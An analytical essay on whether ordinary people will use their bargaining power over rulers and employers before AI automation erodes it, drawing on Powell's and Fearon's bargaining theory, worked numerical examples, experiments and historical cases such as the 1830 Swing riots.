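# Why publics may fail to use their bargaining power before automation removes it

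## What bargaining power the public has and how it could expire unused

Governments and employers depend on ordinary people for work, taxes, soldiers, votes and everyday obedience. People have some bargaining power because they can refuse to supply these things. Artificial intelligence (AI) may weaken that power. If machines can do the work, a state or a company loses less when people stop doing it. Since 2025 several writers have argued that ordinary people should use their bargaining power to secure lasting protections while they still have it, but a public might agree and still not act in time.

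Bargaining power, or leverage, is what a group can make a ruler or employer lose by withholding cooperation, to the extent that the ruler or employer believes the threat. The public is the people who live mainly by their work and hold no office or large capital. A ruler is whoever controls the state or the productive capital and can grant or withdraw benefits, usually a government or governing elite and sometimes an employer.

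### Where leverage comes from

Sociologists have a compact way of putting this. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, treated power as a feature of the relation between two parties, A and B, and wrote it as an equation:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

Emerson held that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence increases with how much B wants something A controls and decreases with how easily B can get it elsewhere. Emerson specified only the direction of each effect and left the exact formula to empirical study. If the public is A and the ruler is B, automation changes what the ruler can get elsewhere. A government may want output, revenue and security as much as ever, but AI gives it another supplier. Emerson also pointed out that power becomes visible only when A demands something B would rather refuse. Between demands it is an unobserved potential, so it can shrink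 without any event to mark the loss.

The law professor Cynthia Estlund makes a similar argument about the workplace in *Losing Leverage* (2023). Employees' power depends largely on how much their leaving would hurt the employer compared with how much it would hurt them. Outsourcing, moving production abroad and automation all make their leaving hurt the employer less. She adds that the option to replace workers weakens them even if the firm never uses it, much as the possibility of a union can raise pay at a firm without one. Estlund presents the link between easier replacement and workers' shrinking power as a hypothesis that she says she lacks the tools to test. If she is right, workers begin to lose leverage when a substitute becomes believable, which may be well before it takes over their work.

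In her presidential address, published in the American Sociological Review (2008), the sociologist Frances Fox Piven asked why people at the bottom of society ever win anything if power comes from wealth, status and force, which are held mostly at the top. Her answer is "interdependent power", the power to withdraw cooperation from an arrangement that needs it. She gave domestic workers as an example in an interview with Global Dialogue, the magazine of the International Sociological Association. If maids and nannies stop coming, the lawyers, accountants and managers who employ them may not get to work either.

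When workers strike, their employer loses output and profit. Tax revenue also depends on work. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays on the politics of AI, Drago and Laine observe that most states earn more when their citizens produce more, which gives governments a reason to build schools, roads and courts. People have also had bargaining power as soldiers. In *Tearing at the Seams*, a review of why elites gave ordinary people the vote, von Knebel (2026) reports that most universal-suffrage laws in Europe date from around major wars. Rulers offered political rights in return for large numbers of willing recruits and the higher taxes needed to pay for them.

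Everyday compliance, such as following instructions, keeping roads clear and not destroying public buildings, is harder to count. People withdraw it through riots and blockades. Piven's examples range from crowds in late medieval cities, who forced the creation of early poor relief, to unemployed Argentinians, whose roadblocks forced their government to start paying unemployment subsidies. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main force behind democracy, because he finds little correlation across countries between heavily armed citizens and democratic government. Gun ownership is a narrow measure of how much trouble a population can cause, though. Von Knebel also reports that Earl Grey, the British prime minister who introduced electoral reform, reputedly said his purpose was to prevent revolution.

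Voters can remove a ruler outright with almost no effort, but an election result takes effect only if officials, courts and soldiers honour it.

The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, reports that seven in ten people in Britain worry about the economic effects of AI. This worry is not bargaining power in itself, but it gives workers what the TUC calls a "window of leverage" because technology companies, business and government all want to spread AI and need workers' acceptance to do so.

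Leverage also differs from a legal right. American employees may lawfully strike over pay, but Estlund explains that under a doctrine dating from 1938, their employer may permanently replace them if they do. The threat of a strike has therefore lost much of its force, though the right remains. Protections a group has already won are also distinct from leverage, because they can outlast the pressure that produced them. Piven notes that after protests subside, opponents reduce the gains but rarely eliminate them: slavery did not return, the segregation laws of the American South stayed dismantled, and unions still exist.

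### The argument

The case for acting early, and for pessimism about whether anyone will, rests on four premises:

1. The public has leverage now.
2. Automation by AI will reduce that leverage, perhaps to very little.
3. While the leverage lasts, the public can exchange it for protections that will outlast it.
4. The public will probably not make the exchange in time.

A protection here is an arrangement that secures the public's income or political voice even if the ruler later changes their mind. The window is the period when the public still has enough leverage to win one.

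To use the window, a public has to notice that its leverage is shrinking. It has to care enough about a future weakness to bear a cost today. Enough people have to act together, and what they obtain has to hold once the pressure is off. Failure at any one of these wastes the window, which makes the pessimistic premise easier to support than it may look. Suppose a public had an 80 per cent chance of managing each, and the chances were independent. It would manage all of them about 41 per cent of the time. (The chances are surely not independent. People who have noticed are more likely to care, so the true odds would be somewhat better than multiplication gives.)

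Drago and Laine argue that powerful actors (states, corporations and bureaucracies) look after people for two reasons. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can affect whether those actors stay in power, by voting or by posing a credible threat. On this argument, AI that replaces labour removes the economic reason and, as it spreads through armies and administrations, much of the political one. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that afflicts many oil states, and expect it to be worse because AI keeps improving and does not run out. In a later essay of *The Intelligence Curse*, they caution that cultures and institutions have a great deal of inertia, and that incentives shape societies in the long run without dictating every outcome.

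Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) without assuming that rulers have a change of heart. They argue that small, steady improvements in AI could take away people's influence even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. As machines become the more competitive choice for work, decision-making, art and even companionship, institutions switch to them one after another, and people lose their say. They also made this case in a position paper for a machine-learning conference, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares the economic part of the worry. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy's need for the whole population, and he fears that this need is already starting to disappear.

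How much this should alarm the public depends on what sustains welfare systems and democratic institutions. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs* (2025), distinguishes three views. On the "thin veneer" view, rulers provide welfare and democracy because people would otherwise strike or revolt, and will stop once people cannot. The "deep utopia" view is that people care about each other's welfare, and that abundance will let them act on it more than scarcity has. Its supporters point to the long rise in charity and redistribution, and to the prospect that AI will make a decent life very cheap. Leicht takes a middle position, the "thick veneer". Institutions would continue for some years after full automation out of habit and shared belief, then decline because nothing would be left to restore them.

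These views lead to very different advice. If the deep utopians are right, the public will get its protections anyway and loses little by not using its bargaining power before automation. If the veneer is thin, a protection lasts only as long as the leverage behind it, so there is no point in winning one. The argument for acting before automation needs something in between, and even then, whatever would erode today's welfare state after automation would also erode a newly won protection. The public could avoid this problem by trading its old leverage for a new kind. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks redistribution schemes by how much control over capital they give citizens. In its deliberately extreme case, each citizen holds a switch that can shut down some machinery, as a strike shuts down labour now.

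### Does automation remove the leverage?

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines full automation as the point at which machines, unaided, perform every economically valuable task better than people. Before then, machines take over some essential tasks while others still need people, and the people who do the remaining tasks can hold up everything that relies on their work. The paper notes that a shortage of robots might for a while favour manual workers over office workers. Some groups could therefore gain bargaining power before nearly everyone loses it, and an electrician and an accountant would then disagree about how urgent the problem is.

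Some work may keep its value however good machines become. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, quotes Alex Imas, who expects income and employment to move towards care, education, hospitality, therapy and crafts, where the human element is part of what the customer pays for. That might keep people employed, but it is less clear that they would keep their bargaining power. The nannies in Piven's example have leverage because they free parents, such as lawyers and managers, to do work the wider economy needs. Once machines do that work, a nannies' strike would disrupt some households but not the wider economy. Leicht makes the general point that people could keep their jobs but lose leverage as those jobs become a smaller part of the economy.

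He is no more hopeful about consumers. He argues that a small group of owners could do most of the consuming, and that people who live on welfare payments spend money the state could have chosen not to give them.

Amodei rejects, with varying confidence, the usual reasons for thinking that human work will hold its value. He thinks slow adoption by firms would only delay the loss of value, and that physical work would be partly protected only until better AI speeds up the development of robots. He is less certain about tasks that benefit from a human touch. Another reason is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. He thinks it starts to fail when AI is thousands of times more productive than a person, because dealing with the person becomes more trouble than it is worth, and because wages could be tiny even where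 trade is still worthwhile. He gives no measurements to support these arguments, and he sells the technology. The point about tiny wages matters most for bargaining power, because workers whose labor is worth very little to employers have little to threaten to withhold, even if they still have jobs.

Piven argued in 2008 that globalisation increases the potential for popular power, whereas Estlund counts moving jobs abroad among the things that weaken workers. Both could be right about globalisation, since a long supply chain makes each worker easier to replace but also puts more workers in a position to disrupt it. Piven's argument is hard to extend to AI, because a supply chain run by machines has fewer people in it who could refuse to cooperate.

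The public's remaining source of bargaining power is the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, so the safeguards against most kinds of disempowerment are political. Trammell and Ho also note that citizens living on a basic income would still elect the people who tax and regulate companies. If the vote keeps its force, people without work will still have an easy and effective way to influence government, and the premise that automation removes their leverage is at best half true. Drago and Laine doubt that the vote has force on its own. They argue that citizens can remove their leaders because leaders depend on them for both the economy and the army.

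The record of democracies does not settle whether votes alone would protect the public. Von Knebel cites data showing 42 countries becoming more autocratic in 2023, and a study in which only a fifth of the democracies that began to slide avoided breakdown. Rulers in all those countries still needed workers and soldiers, so the figures show that votes can fail even with other leverage behind them, but don't measure how votes would fare alone. On the other side, Drago and Laine themselves cite research in which countries that were already fairly democratic when they discovered oil escaped the usual political damage. In *Is Democracy a Fad?*, Ben Garfinkel warns against reading much into democracy's two centuries of growth, since trends of that length often reverse, and even the Egyptian practice of mummifying the dead ended after about three thousand years.

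### Can protections outlast the leverage that won them?

Almost every developed country makes large, regular payments to people whose labour it does not value highly: the destitute, the disabled and above all the elderly. Trammell and Ho cite this against the claim that support must end when labour loses its value, and they sketch how such payments could continue indefinitely. A rich citizen who evades tax today faces a legal system funded by other rich citizens, who each pay their taxes because they would face the same punishment if they refused. This arrangement does not depend on the recipients being able to strike. Trammell and Ho do not consider the point decisive. They compare the arrangement to a world in which robot owners happen to hold each other to a habit of annual giving, which a shock or a renegotiation among the wealthy could end, and they understand why people would want a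 firmer guarantee.

The elderly are a weaker example than they look, because they vote, many of them paid for earlier pensioners while they worked, and the workers who now pay for them expect to be old one day. Leicht builds on that last point, arguing that redistribution works today because most people work, face similar risks and can imagine themselves in each other's place. He argues that full automation would end that shared experience. A few people would own the productive capital, the rest would live on transfers, and the owners would eventually ask why they were paying. He expects support to be cut slowly, with a suggestion that recipients should be grateful for what remains.

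Leicht's evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He cites the cuts to USAID, the American foreign-aid agency, to show that a very rich country will drop even small and helpful spending when the recipients have no leverage. But those recipients lived abroad and had no vote, unlike American pensioners. He also concedes that redistribution kept growing while armies became smaller and more technical, a change that should have slowed redistribution if it depended on the threat of violence from below.

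His position carries weight because wrongly dismissing it would do more harm than wrongly accepting it. If he is too gloomy, the public will have gone to some trouble for protections it did not need. But if he is right, the signs of erosion will be gradual and hard to read, and by the time they are clear the public will be unable to force a repair.

Some unions are already using their leverage to win protections from employers, on a small scale. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, negotiated a ban on replacing actors with AI replicas without their consent. Workers at the video-game company ZeniMax won a contract that requires AI to support rather than replace them and obliges management to negotiate before introducing new AI tools. Such terms are spreading fastest in industries with a long history of unions,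 which fits the premise that leverage can win concessions. These concessions may not last, because union contracts come up for renewal and the union will then bargain with whatever leverage it has left.

### How near full automation may be

Estimates of how much time the public has differ widely. Amodei predicted in January 2026 that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He suspected that AI capable of most or all jobs would exist in much less than five years, but that slow adoption would delay its effect on employment. Drago and Laine, writing in 2025, could not rule out that AI systems improving other AI systems would set off an explosive advance in 2027, but they expected a more gradual acceleration, with robotics as the bottleneck. Leicht, also writing in 2025, did not believe that AI was heading for full automation. He expected it to remain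 much better at some tasks than at others for the foreseeable future, which would leave people with work worth paying for.

These forecasts concern different things, and automating half of all entry-level office jobs would fall far short of automating every valuable task. If Estlund's hypothesis about believable substitutes holds, the public would lose its bargaining power before the last job is automated. The only measured trend is in the inputs to AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power behind the leading models doubles every six months. Amodei and Leicht could both accept that estimate and still disagree about how much human work AI will replace.

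## Bargaining with a ruler who is growing stronger

A clear-sighted, patient and united public is a useful benchmark for judging how much a real public loses by not using its bargaining power in time. Economists and political scientists have studied bargaining in strikes and wars, where one side often expects to be weaker the next year. Their theory implies that the benchmark public would sometimes force a settlement immediately, despite heavy losses, and sometimes accept a yearly payment that shrinks to nothing.

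### Why bargaining ever ends in a fight

A strike costs workers their wages and the employer its output. If both sides could foresee how it would end, they could sign the same settlement beforehand and share what the strike would have destroyed. So the better a theory predicts how strikes end, the less reason it gives anyone to strike. Economists call this Hicks's paradox, after the British economist John Hicks. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, the political scientist Robert Powell compares it to the puzzle of war and notes that formal work on war has started from the same question since the mid-1990s.

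In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) argued that under very broad conditions there is a settlement that both sides would prefer to a risky and costly fight. Suppose two sides dispute 100 units of wealth, each has an even chance of winning, and a fight would destroy 20 units. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 40. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stops rational leaders from finding such a split. Fearon thought that essentially only private information and the inability to commit could do so.

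Private information is the more familiar explanation. An employer knows its profits and the union does not, so the employer gains by understating them. A high demand from the union risks a refusal and a strike, while a low one may get it less than the firm would have paid. The union's best demand usually carries some risk of a strike.

Powell accepts that this explains how many conflicts start, but doubts that it explains the long ones. A quarter of civil wars last ten years or more, and by then each side has a good idea of what the other can do. In the standard models, a country that knows exactly what would satisfy its rival always prefers to concede it. Powell points out that Britain instead became less willing to concede in 1939, when Hitler's occupation of the rest of Czechoslovakia made it surer of his aims.

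Another possible explanation is that some things, such as a throne or a holy place, cannot be divided. Fearon allowed that this could cause a war in principle but doubted that it often does. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argued that it is a form of commitment problem rather than a separate explanation. Two claimants with equal chances of winning a throne in a ruinous war would both prefer to draw lots for it, since the odds would be the same and they would avoid the ruin. But the loser would have to accept the result, and there may be nobody to enforce it.

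This is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides would prefer fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. A ruler might offer the public a generous permanent income in return for industrial peace, and both would do better than after a fight. But after automation the public will have no way to make the ruler pay. If the public foresees this, it may choose to fight while it can still win, even if neither side is mistaken.

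### When no deal will hold

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the same mechanism in models of coups, revolutions, civil wars, wars between states and disputes between political parties. In all of them, two sides divide an income every period, and neither can commit to future divisions. Each side can also use some form of power to secure a share permanently, but doing so destroys part of the income. The share each side could secure changes over time.

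Take the public as the side that is weakening. Let W(t) be what it can secure by fighting in year t, counted as the present value of all the income it can then expect. Let Y be a year's output. The discount factor, δ, is the weight that people give to income next year compared with the same income now, so a δ of 0.9 makes 100 next year worth 90 today. No deal will hold if

Y + δW(t+1) < W(t)

The left side is the most the public can get by waiting. The ruler can pay it all of this year's output, Y, and the public can still fight next year for W(t+1). If the total is less than what the public can secure by fighting today, the ruler cannot buy peace, even though it wants to.

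This version assumes that the ruler makes every offer and never pays more than it must. Powell's general condition holds whoever makes the offers. It lets the public have everything in later years except what the ruler could secure for itself by fighting next year, R(t+1). If output is the same every year and V is the present value of all of it, bargaining is sure to break down when

Y + δ[V − R(t+1)] < W(t)

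With some rearranging this becomes

δR(t+1) − R(t) > V − [W(t) + R(t)]

The left side measures how much the ruler's position improves in one year. The right side is what the two parties save by not fighting, which Powell calls the bargaining surplus. The parties are certain to fight if the ruler's gain in a year is larger than this surplus.

A "fight" here is any costly attempt to settle the matter for good, such as a general strike, a revolution or a constitutional crisis. Preventive bargaining means forcing a settlement now because one expects to be weaker later.

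### A fast loss and a slow one

In an illustrative example, output is 100 a year and the discount factor is 0.9, so all output from this year on has a present value of 1,000. A fight permanently destroys a fifth of output and gives the winner the rest, which is worth 800. A public with a 60 per cent chance of winning can therefore expect 480 from a fight.

Suppose automation will cut the public's chance of winning a fight to 10 per cent next year. Fighting next year would be worth 80, or 72 in today's terms. If the public waits, it can get at most 100 now and 72 later, a total of 172, so it should fight now.

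Powell's general condition gives the same answer under assumptions more favorable to the public. Next year the ruler could secure 720 by fighting, which leaves at most 280 of the 1,000 for the public. That is worth 252 today, and adding this year's 100 gives 352, well short of the 480 the public could get by fighting now. Equivalently, the ruler's position improves by 328 in a year, while peace saves only 200.

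If the ruler makes all the offers, the public fights whenever its chance of winning will fall below about 53 per cent next year, a loss of just over seven points. Under the general condition, a fight is certain only if the chance will fall below about 28 per cent. Between 28 and 53 per cent, the result depends on who sets the terms.

The ruler could avoid the fight if it could pay more than one year's output at once. Powell notes that this is why access to borrowing or outside help eases the problem. Here the ruler would need to hand over 408 immediately, in money or assets it could not later take back.

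If the public's chance of winning a fight falls by one percentage point a year, the ruler has to give the public only the difference between the value of fighting this year and the discounted value of fighting next year.

| Year | Public's chance of winning | Value of fighting | Payment that keeps the peace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 480 | 55.2 |
| 30 | 30% | 240 | 31.2 |
| 50 | 10% | 80 | 15.2 |
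| 59 | 1% | 8 | 8.0 |
| 60 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The ruler can afford every one of these payments, so the two sides never fight. Together the payments are worth 480 in year 0, exactly what the public could have expected from fighting. But the people alive in year 60 get nothing, because the payments went to those who lived before them. A fast loss of power provokes a crisis while the public can still win something from it, whereas a slow loss allows the ruler to buy off the public every year until it has no power left.

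Discounting makes this look less important than it is. If the public's chance had stayed at 60 per cent, the ruler would have had to pay 48 a year for ever. At a discount factor of 0.9, all the payments from year 60 on would together be worth less than 1 in year 0.

In theory, the public could escape this problem by saving. Of the 55.2 it receives in the first year, 48 is what its strength would earn if it stayed constant, and the other 7.2 compensates it for the point of strength it is about to lose. If the public spent only 48 a year and invested everything above that at a return matching the discount factor (about 11 per cent), by year 60 it would own a fund of 480, which would pay 48 a year forever. But each generation would have to save for the next, and by then the ruler would have nothing to fear from the public and could take the fund.

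### Slow losses that still end in a fight

Krainin (2017) showed that slow shifts in power can also cause conflict if they persist, sometimes after a delay.

Patience is one reason the public might fight. If it gives next year's income a weight of 0.99 instead of 0.9, a 60 per cent chance of winning is worth 4,800, because the distant future counts for much more. The ruler would have to pay 127.2 this year to make up for a one-point fall in that chance. It has only 100, so the public fights if the ruler is the one making offers.

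A less destructive fight makes peace harder still. Suppose a fight destroyed only a tenth of output, and the public could expect 5,400 from it. Handing over the entire output for 60 years would be worth about 4,530 today, and the most the public could hope to keep after that would add about 550, for a total of about 5,080. No single year's shift in power is nearly large enough to meet Powell's general condition, but sixty years of shifts together leave the ruler unable to make a good enough offer. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, cite an experiment by Tingley that fits this reasoning, in which players who put more weight on the future fought more preventive wars.

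A fight can be delayed if the public's chance of winning declines slowly at first and then suddenly. Suppose it falls by a point a year for ten years, to 50 per cent, and then drops to 10 per cent in one year. The ruler can buy peace for the first ten years, but just before the drop it would have to pay 328, which is more than it can, so the public fights. A public that had foreseen the drop would have lost nothing by taking the payments first, so long as it still fought before the drop. Automation might follow such a path if machines quickly learn the last essential tasks that still need people.

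Some publics are so weak that the ruler can buy them off however quickly they are losing power. In the original illustration, a public with a 12.5 per cent chance of winning can expect 100 from fighting, which is exactly one year's output. The ruler could buy it off with that year's output even if its chance of winning were going to vanish the next year. A public that stays calm while rapidly losing bargaining power could therefore be one that had little of it left.

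Powell wonders whether power shifts fast enough for his condition to matter. He had earlier judged that differences in economic growth change military power too slowly to cause wars in this way, though he admits that such simple models are hard to fit with realistic numbers. The weakening side can also offset some of its decline by spending more on arms. Similarly, a public could organise, which would let it secure more without changing how much anyone needs its work. Whether the fast or the slow case is the better guide depends largely on how fast AI will replace human work, and Amodei and Leicht disagree about that.

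### Do people force the issue in time?

Some of the best evidence comes from American state legislatures, where a single election can shift a lot of power. A party that expects to lose its majority can protect its policies by making them harder to change, though this also makes them harder for the party itself to change. De Figueiredo and Vanden Bergh, whose work Powell summarises, found that Democrats who thought their control was temporary were more likely to pass laws requiring state agencies to follow set procedures, such as giving notice and accepting court review. De Figueiredo found that fiscal conservatives in a weak political position were more likely than secure ones to propose letting governors veto individual budget items.

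These politicians did what the theory recommends, without violence. They were also professionals who knew the election date and had a majority that could pass a law quickly. Powell calls this the strongest statistical evidence for the mechanism, but warns that we can learn little from it about places where institutions are weak.

Abbink and colleagues tested the logic on students at a Chinese university. Two players divided ten tokens in each of two stages. One player, who was growing stronger, made an offer at each stage, and the other could accept it or fight. A fight ended the game, with each player losing five tokens and the winner taking all twenty. The weakening player had an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight in the first stage and only 30 per cent in the second.

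Fighting was thus worth 11 tokens on average at the first stage (20 × 0.8 − 5) and one at the second. A player who waited could count on ten at most, because the other player could offer all of the first ten tokens and would then have no reason to offer any more. In theory the weakening player should always fight at once. The researchers then changed one feature at a time.

| Version | Value of fighting at once | What theory predicts | Share who fought at once |
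| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic game | 11 | Fight | 56.6% |
| Smaller loss of power (first-stage chance of 70%) | 9 | Peace | 41.0% |
| Binding offer for the second stage | 11 | Peace | 44.3% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | 7 | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | 15 | Fight | 71.8% |
| Players can chat first | 11 | Fight | 28.9% |
| Same two players for all 20 rounds | 11 | Fight | 37.4% |

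Every change that should have reduced fighting did so, but by much less than the theory predicts. Allowing binding offers, which removes the commitment problem, cut the share of fights by only 12 percentage points. This was partly because the stronger player often offered too little. In 42 per cent of cases the binding offers came to less than the 11 tokens needed to match the value of a fight, and most of those cases ended in a fight.

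The players understood the problem. The stronger player could announce a non-binding plan for the second stage, but these announcements had no detectable effect on whether the other player fought. The other player was wise to disregard them, since the average second-stage offer in the basic game was less than half a token out of ten.

More surprisingly, the binding offers raised the weakening players' average earnings from 10.2 to 11.8 tokens, while the stronger players' earnings hardly changed. In theory the stronger player should gain most from being able to make a binding promise. If real rulers gain as little as these students did, they have less reason to offer binding protections, and a public would have to insist on them.

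In the basic game the weakening player passed up the better chance about 43 per cent of the time. This was at most a small mistake, since ten certain tokens may well be preferable to a gamble worth 11, and some players probably thought that ten was a fair share. These reasons are weaker when fighting cost one token and was worth 15, yet players still passed up the fight 28 per cent of the time. They knew the exact odds, did not have to organise anyone and were playing for about ten dollars. A real public would have to estimate the odds for itself, and could lose far more by fighting.

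Talking to each other nearly halved the fighting, and many pairs agreed on an equal split. The weakening players earned about as much as before (10.4 tokens against 10.2). In this experiment, peace did not leave the weaker side worse off, but the stakes were small and the players could not use the first stage to make themselves stronger.

### A population in place of a state

Powell's models have two actors who each make one decision, which does not describe a population. Powell points out that a third actor could shift the balance between the other two very quickly by changing sides. He cites a study by Fearon and Laitin of 30 randomly chosen civil wars, which found that a change in foreign support for one side often coincided with the end of the war. Soldiers, engineers or power-station workers could shift the balance within a country in a similar way. If they sided with the ruler, the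 rest of the public could suddenly lose its leverage, long before machines had replaced anyone.

A ruler who faces a divided population can pay only the groups that could still do damage. This would cost him less than the payments in the illustration, so the slow case may be even worse for most people than the table suggests.

Preventive bargaining also makes sense only if the public can win something that will last. In the models, the winner of a fight removes the loser and keeps everything that is left, for ever. But a public that wins a general strike or a revolution has to put somebody in charge, and whoever that is will control the same machines and face the same weakening public. If the gains lasted only two years, a 60 per cent chance of winning would be worth 91.2 in the original illustration. The old ruler could then buy off the public with less than one year's output, however fast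 the public's leverage was disappearing.

Citizens could vote today on how to divide all future income, but Powell notes that such an agreement may not hold if the real power of different groups changes later. The same objection applies to a ruler's promise.

Yearly payments also depend on a threat that stays believable. Powell describes a separate reason for war, that deterring a rival forever can cost more than trying to remove the threat once. Unions and protest movements carry a similar burden when they keep a strike fund full or their members ready to march. A public that tires of this burden may give up its threat rather than fight as a state might, and the ruler can then stop paying.

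Accepting a deal may also speed up the public's loss of bargaining power. Fearon studied bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power, such as strategically important territory, and Powell showed that his own condition also covers these cases. A union that agrees to new machines in return for higher pay is in the same position, since the machines make its next strike less effective. It might do better to bargain over how fast the employer brings in the machines.

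Finally, people die at different times, so they do not all want the same deal. In the slow case, a worker aged 50 would receive at least 31.2 a year until age 80 and might reasonably see no need to fight. A child born in the first year would be 60 when the payments stopped.

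## When acting early backfires, and the alternative of slowing the loss

The child in that example has the most to gain if the public forces a settlement early. But the case for doing so assumes that the public's leverage is about to fall, that using it will not make matters worse, and that the public knows what to ask for. A public that doubts any of this can bargain over how fast the ruler gains strength, rather than fight or wait.

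### A false alarm in 1964

Americans have heard before that machines were about to make workers dispensable. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, argued that computers combined with self-regulating machines had begun an era of almost unlimited output that would need less and less human work. The committee sent its memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson that March, and a White House lawyer replied.

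To support its claim, the committee cited growth in output per hour of more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the post-war average. Unemployment had not yet fallen below 5.5 per cent in the 1960s, and the committee thought that 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count. It credited private industry with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962. It expected almost no new private jobs in the coming years and asked the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

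Sixty years later, most American adults still work and get most of their income from their jobs. The committee had mentioned and rejected the standard reply from economists, that there was more unmet demand for goods and public services than it seemed and that meeting it would create jobs. For the following decades, the economists were closer to the truth.

A wrong forecast in the past doesn't mean that current forecasts are wrong. The committee repeated the labour secretary's claim that new machines had, on average, skills equivalent to a high-school diploma, which now looks like a wild overestimate. Claims about current AI are easier to check, because people can give a system a task and see whether it succeeds. But the committee was also too quick to draw conclusions about jobs from what machines could do, and people can still make that mistake.

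A false alarm does more harm if it leads the public to fight than if it leads the public to campaign. In the earlier illustration, a public with a 60 per cent chance of winning can expect 480 from fighting now. Suppose the ruler offers it a whole year's output of 100 to put off the fight, and from next year the two sides share equally whatever peace saves. If the alarm is true and the public's chance is about to drop to 10 per cent, its position next year will be worth 180. If the alarm is false, it will be worth 580. Fighting now is then the better choice only if the public thinks the alarm is more than about 39 per cent likely to be true. A public that doubts the alarm can reasonably wait for better evidence, though each year it waits, it risks losing the chance to act.

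### Provoking replacement or repression

Suppose a machine costs 105 a year and the worker it could replace costs 100, so the employer keeps the worker. If a union wins a raise to 110, or the employer starts to expect strikes that cost 10 a year per worker, the machine becomes cheaper. Pressure can therefore speed up replacement when the two costs are close. Pressure matters less when the machine is already much cheaper, since the employer will want it anyway. Governments can also prepare for future strikes, as Britain's did when it stockpiled coal after the miners' victories of the 1970s.

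Riots named after the mythical Captain Swing swept rural England from August 1830. They show how a ruler may respond to a fight over machines. Threshing, beating grain loose from its husk, had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. Horse-powered machines raised output per worker about fivefold, and water-powered ones about tenfold. Labourers and village craftsmen responded with arson, looting and machine-breaking in more than 3,000 incidents. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

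Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They matched mentions of the machines in newspaper advertisements and farming surveys with riot records for 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1 per cent of parishes with a known machine and 13.6 per cent of those without.

Farmers may have avoided machines where they feared trouble, which would hide part of the machines' effect on riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type, because early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, which English farmers tended to grow on lighter soils. Allowing for population and other differences, Caprettini and Voth estimated that a parish with entirely heavy soil had 0.034 fewer known machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with no heavy soil. Dividing the difference in riots by the difference in machines gives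 about 6.4 riots per machine.

The records missed most machines, which may explain why that number is so high when the average parish had only 0.3 riots. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had advertisements mentioning one. If the records missed machines at the same rate everywhere, the estimate would be less than one riot per actual machine.

The government sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Caprettini and Voth credit the riots with helping to bring about institutional reform, but the Reform Act of 1832 did not give the vote to the farm labourers who had taken the risk of rioting.

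The riots do not seem to have sped up mechanisation. An earlier working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that the adoption of new technology and the rate of patenting slowed for decades in the areas the riots had affected. The published article does not include this finding, so it deserves less weight than the rest. Even if it is right, it does not show whether strikes speed up mechanisation, because strikes make it more expensive to employ people, whereas breaking machines makes it more expensive to own them.

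Caprettini and Voth also found that the link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those nearby. They think labourers who could leave for a factory job had less reason to riot, though they call this evidence only suggestive. If AI replaced workers in most industries at once, few would have other jobs to go to, and both unrest and repression would be more likely.

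### Terms that suit the wrong future

A public that uses its bargaining power early may win the wrong things. Besides a guaranteed income, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution asked for 100,000 extra teachers a year, up to a million low-cost homes a year and a public power system that would burn coal from depressed mining areas. Two of its members, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, objected in a footnote that such proposals suited an economy of scarcity better than the age of abundance the committee's memorandum predicted.

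Even a simple promise of money can become outdated. Leicht points out that what counts as a normal life changes as countries get richer. The life of a coal miner in 1900 might be cheap to provide today, but nobody can buy it. If the public secured a fixed 48 out of an output of 100, and output then grew by 5 per cent a year for thirty years, its share would fall to 11 per cent. A promise of 48 per cent of output would keep pace, but the ruler would probably measure output and could understate it.

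The public could ask for terms that a later government can adjust. This would help if the future turned out differently than expected, but a hostile ruler could also weaken the terms more easily.

### Bargaining over the source of the shift

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that repeatedly divide territory. Each state's share this year determines its chance of winning a war next year, so giving up land weakens it. Each year one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or fights. Fearon proved that the states never fight if they can divide the territory as finely as they like, if the odds of winning change smoothly with territory, and if neither state enjoys gambling for its own sake. Under these conditions, the proposer can always find a demand small enough that the other state prefers to accept it.

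The same reasoning applies if the "territory" is the share of the economy that the ruler can run without the public's cooperation. In Fearon's simplest case, where each side's chance of winning equals its share, the ruler's share grows each year by

c(1 − δ)²

Here c is what the public would lose in a fight, measured in years of total output, and δ is the discount factor. If the public would lose two years' output and δ is 0.9, the ruler's share grows by two percentage points a year. If the two sides started with equal shares, the public would have nothing left after 25 years, and fighting would never have been worthwhile for it.

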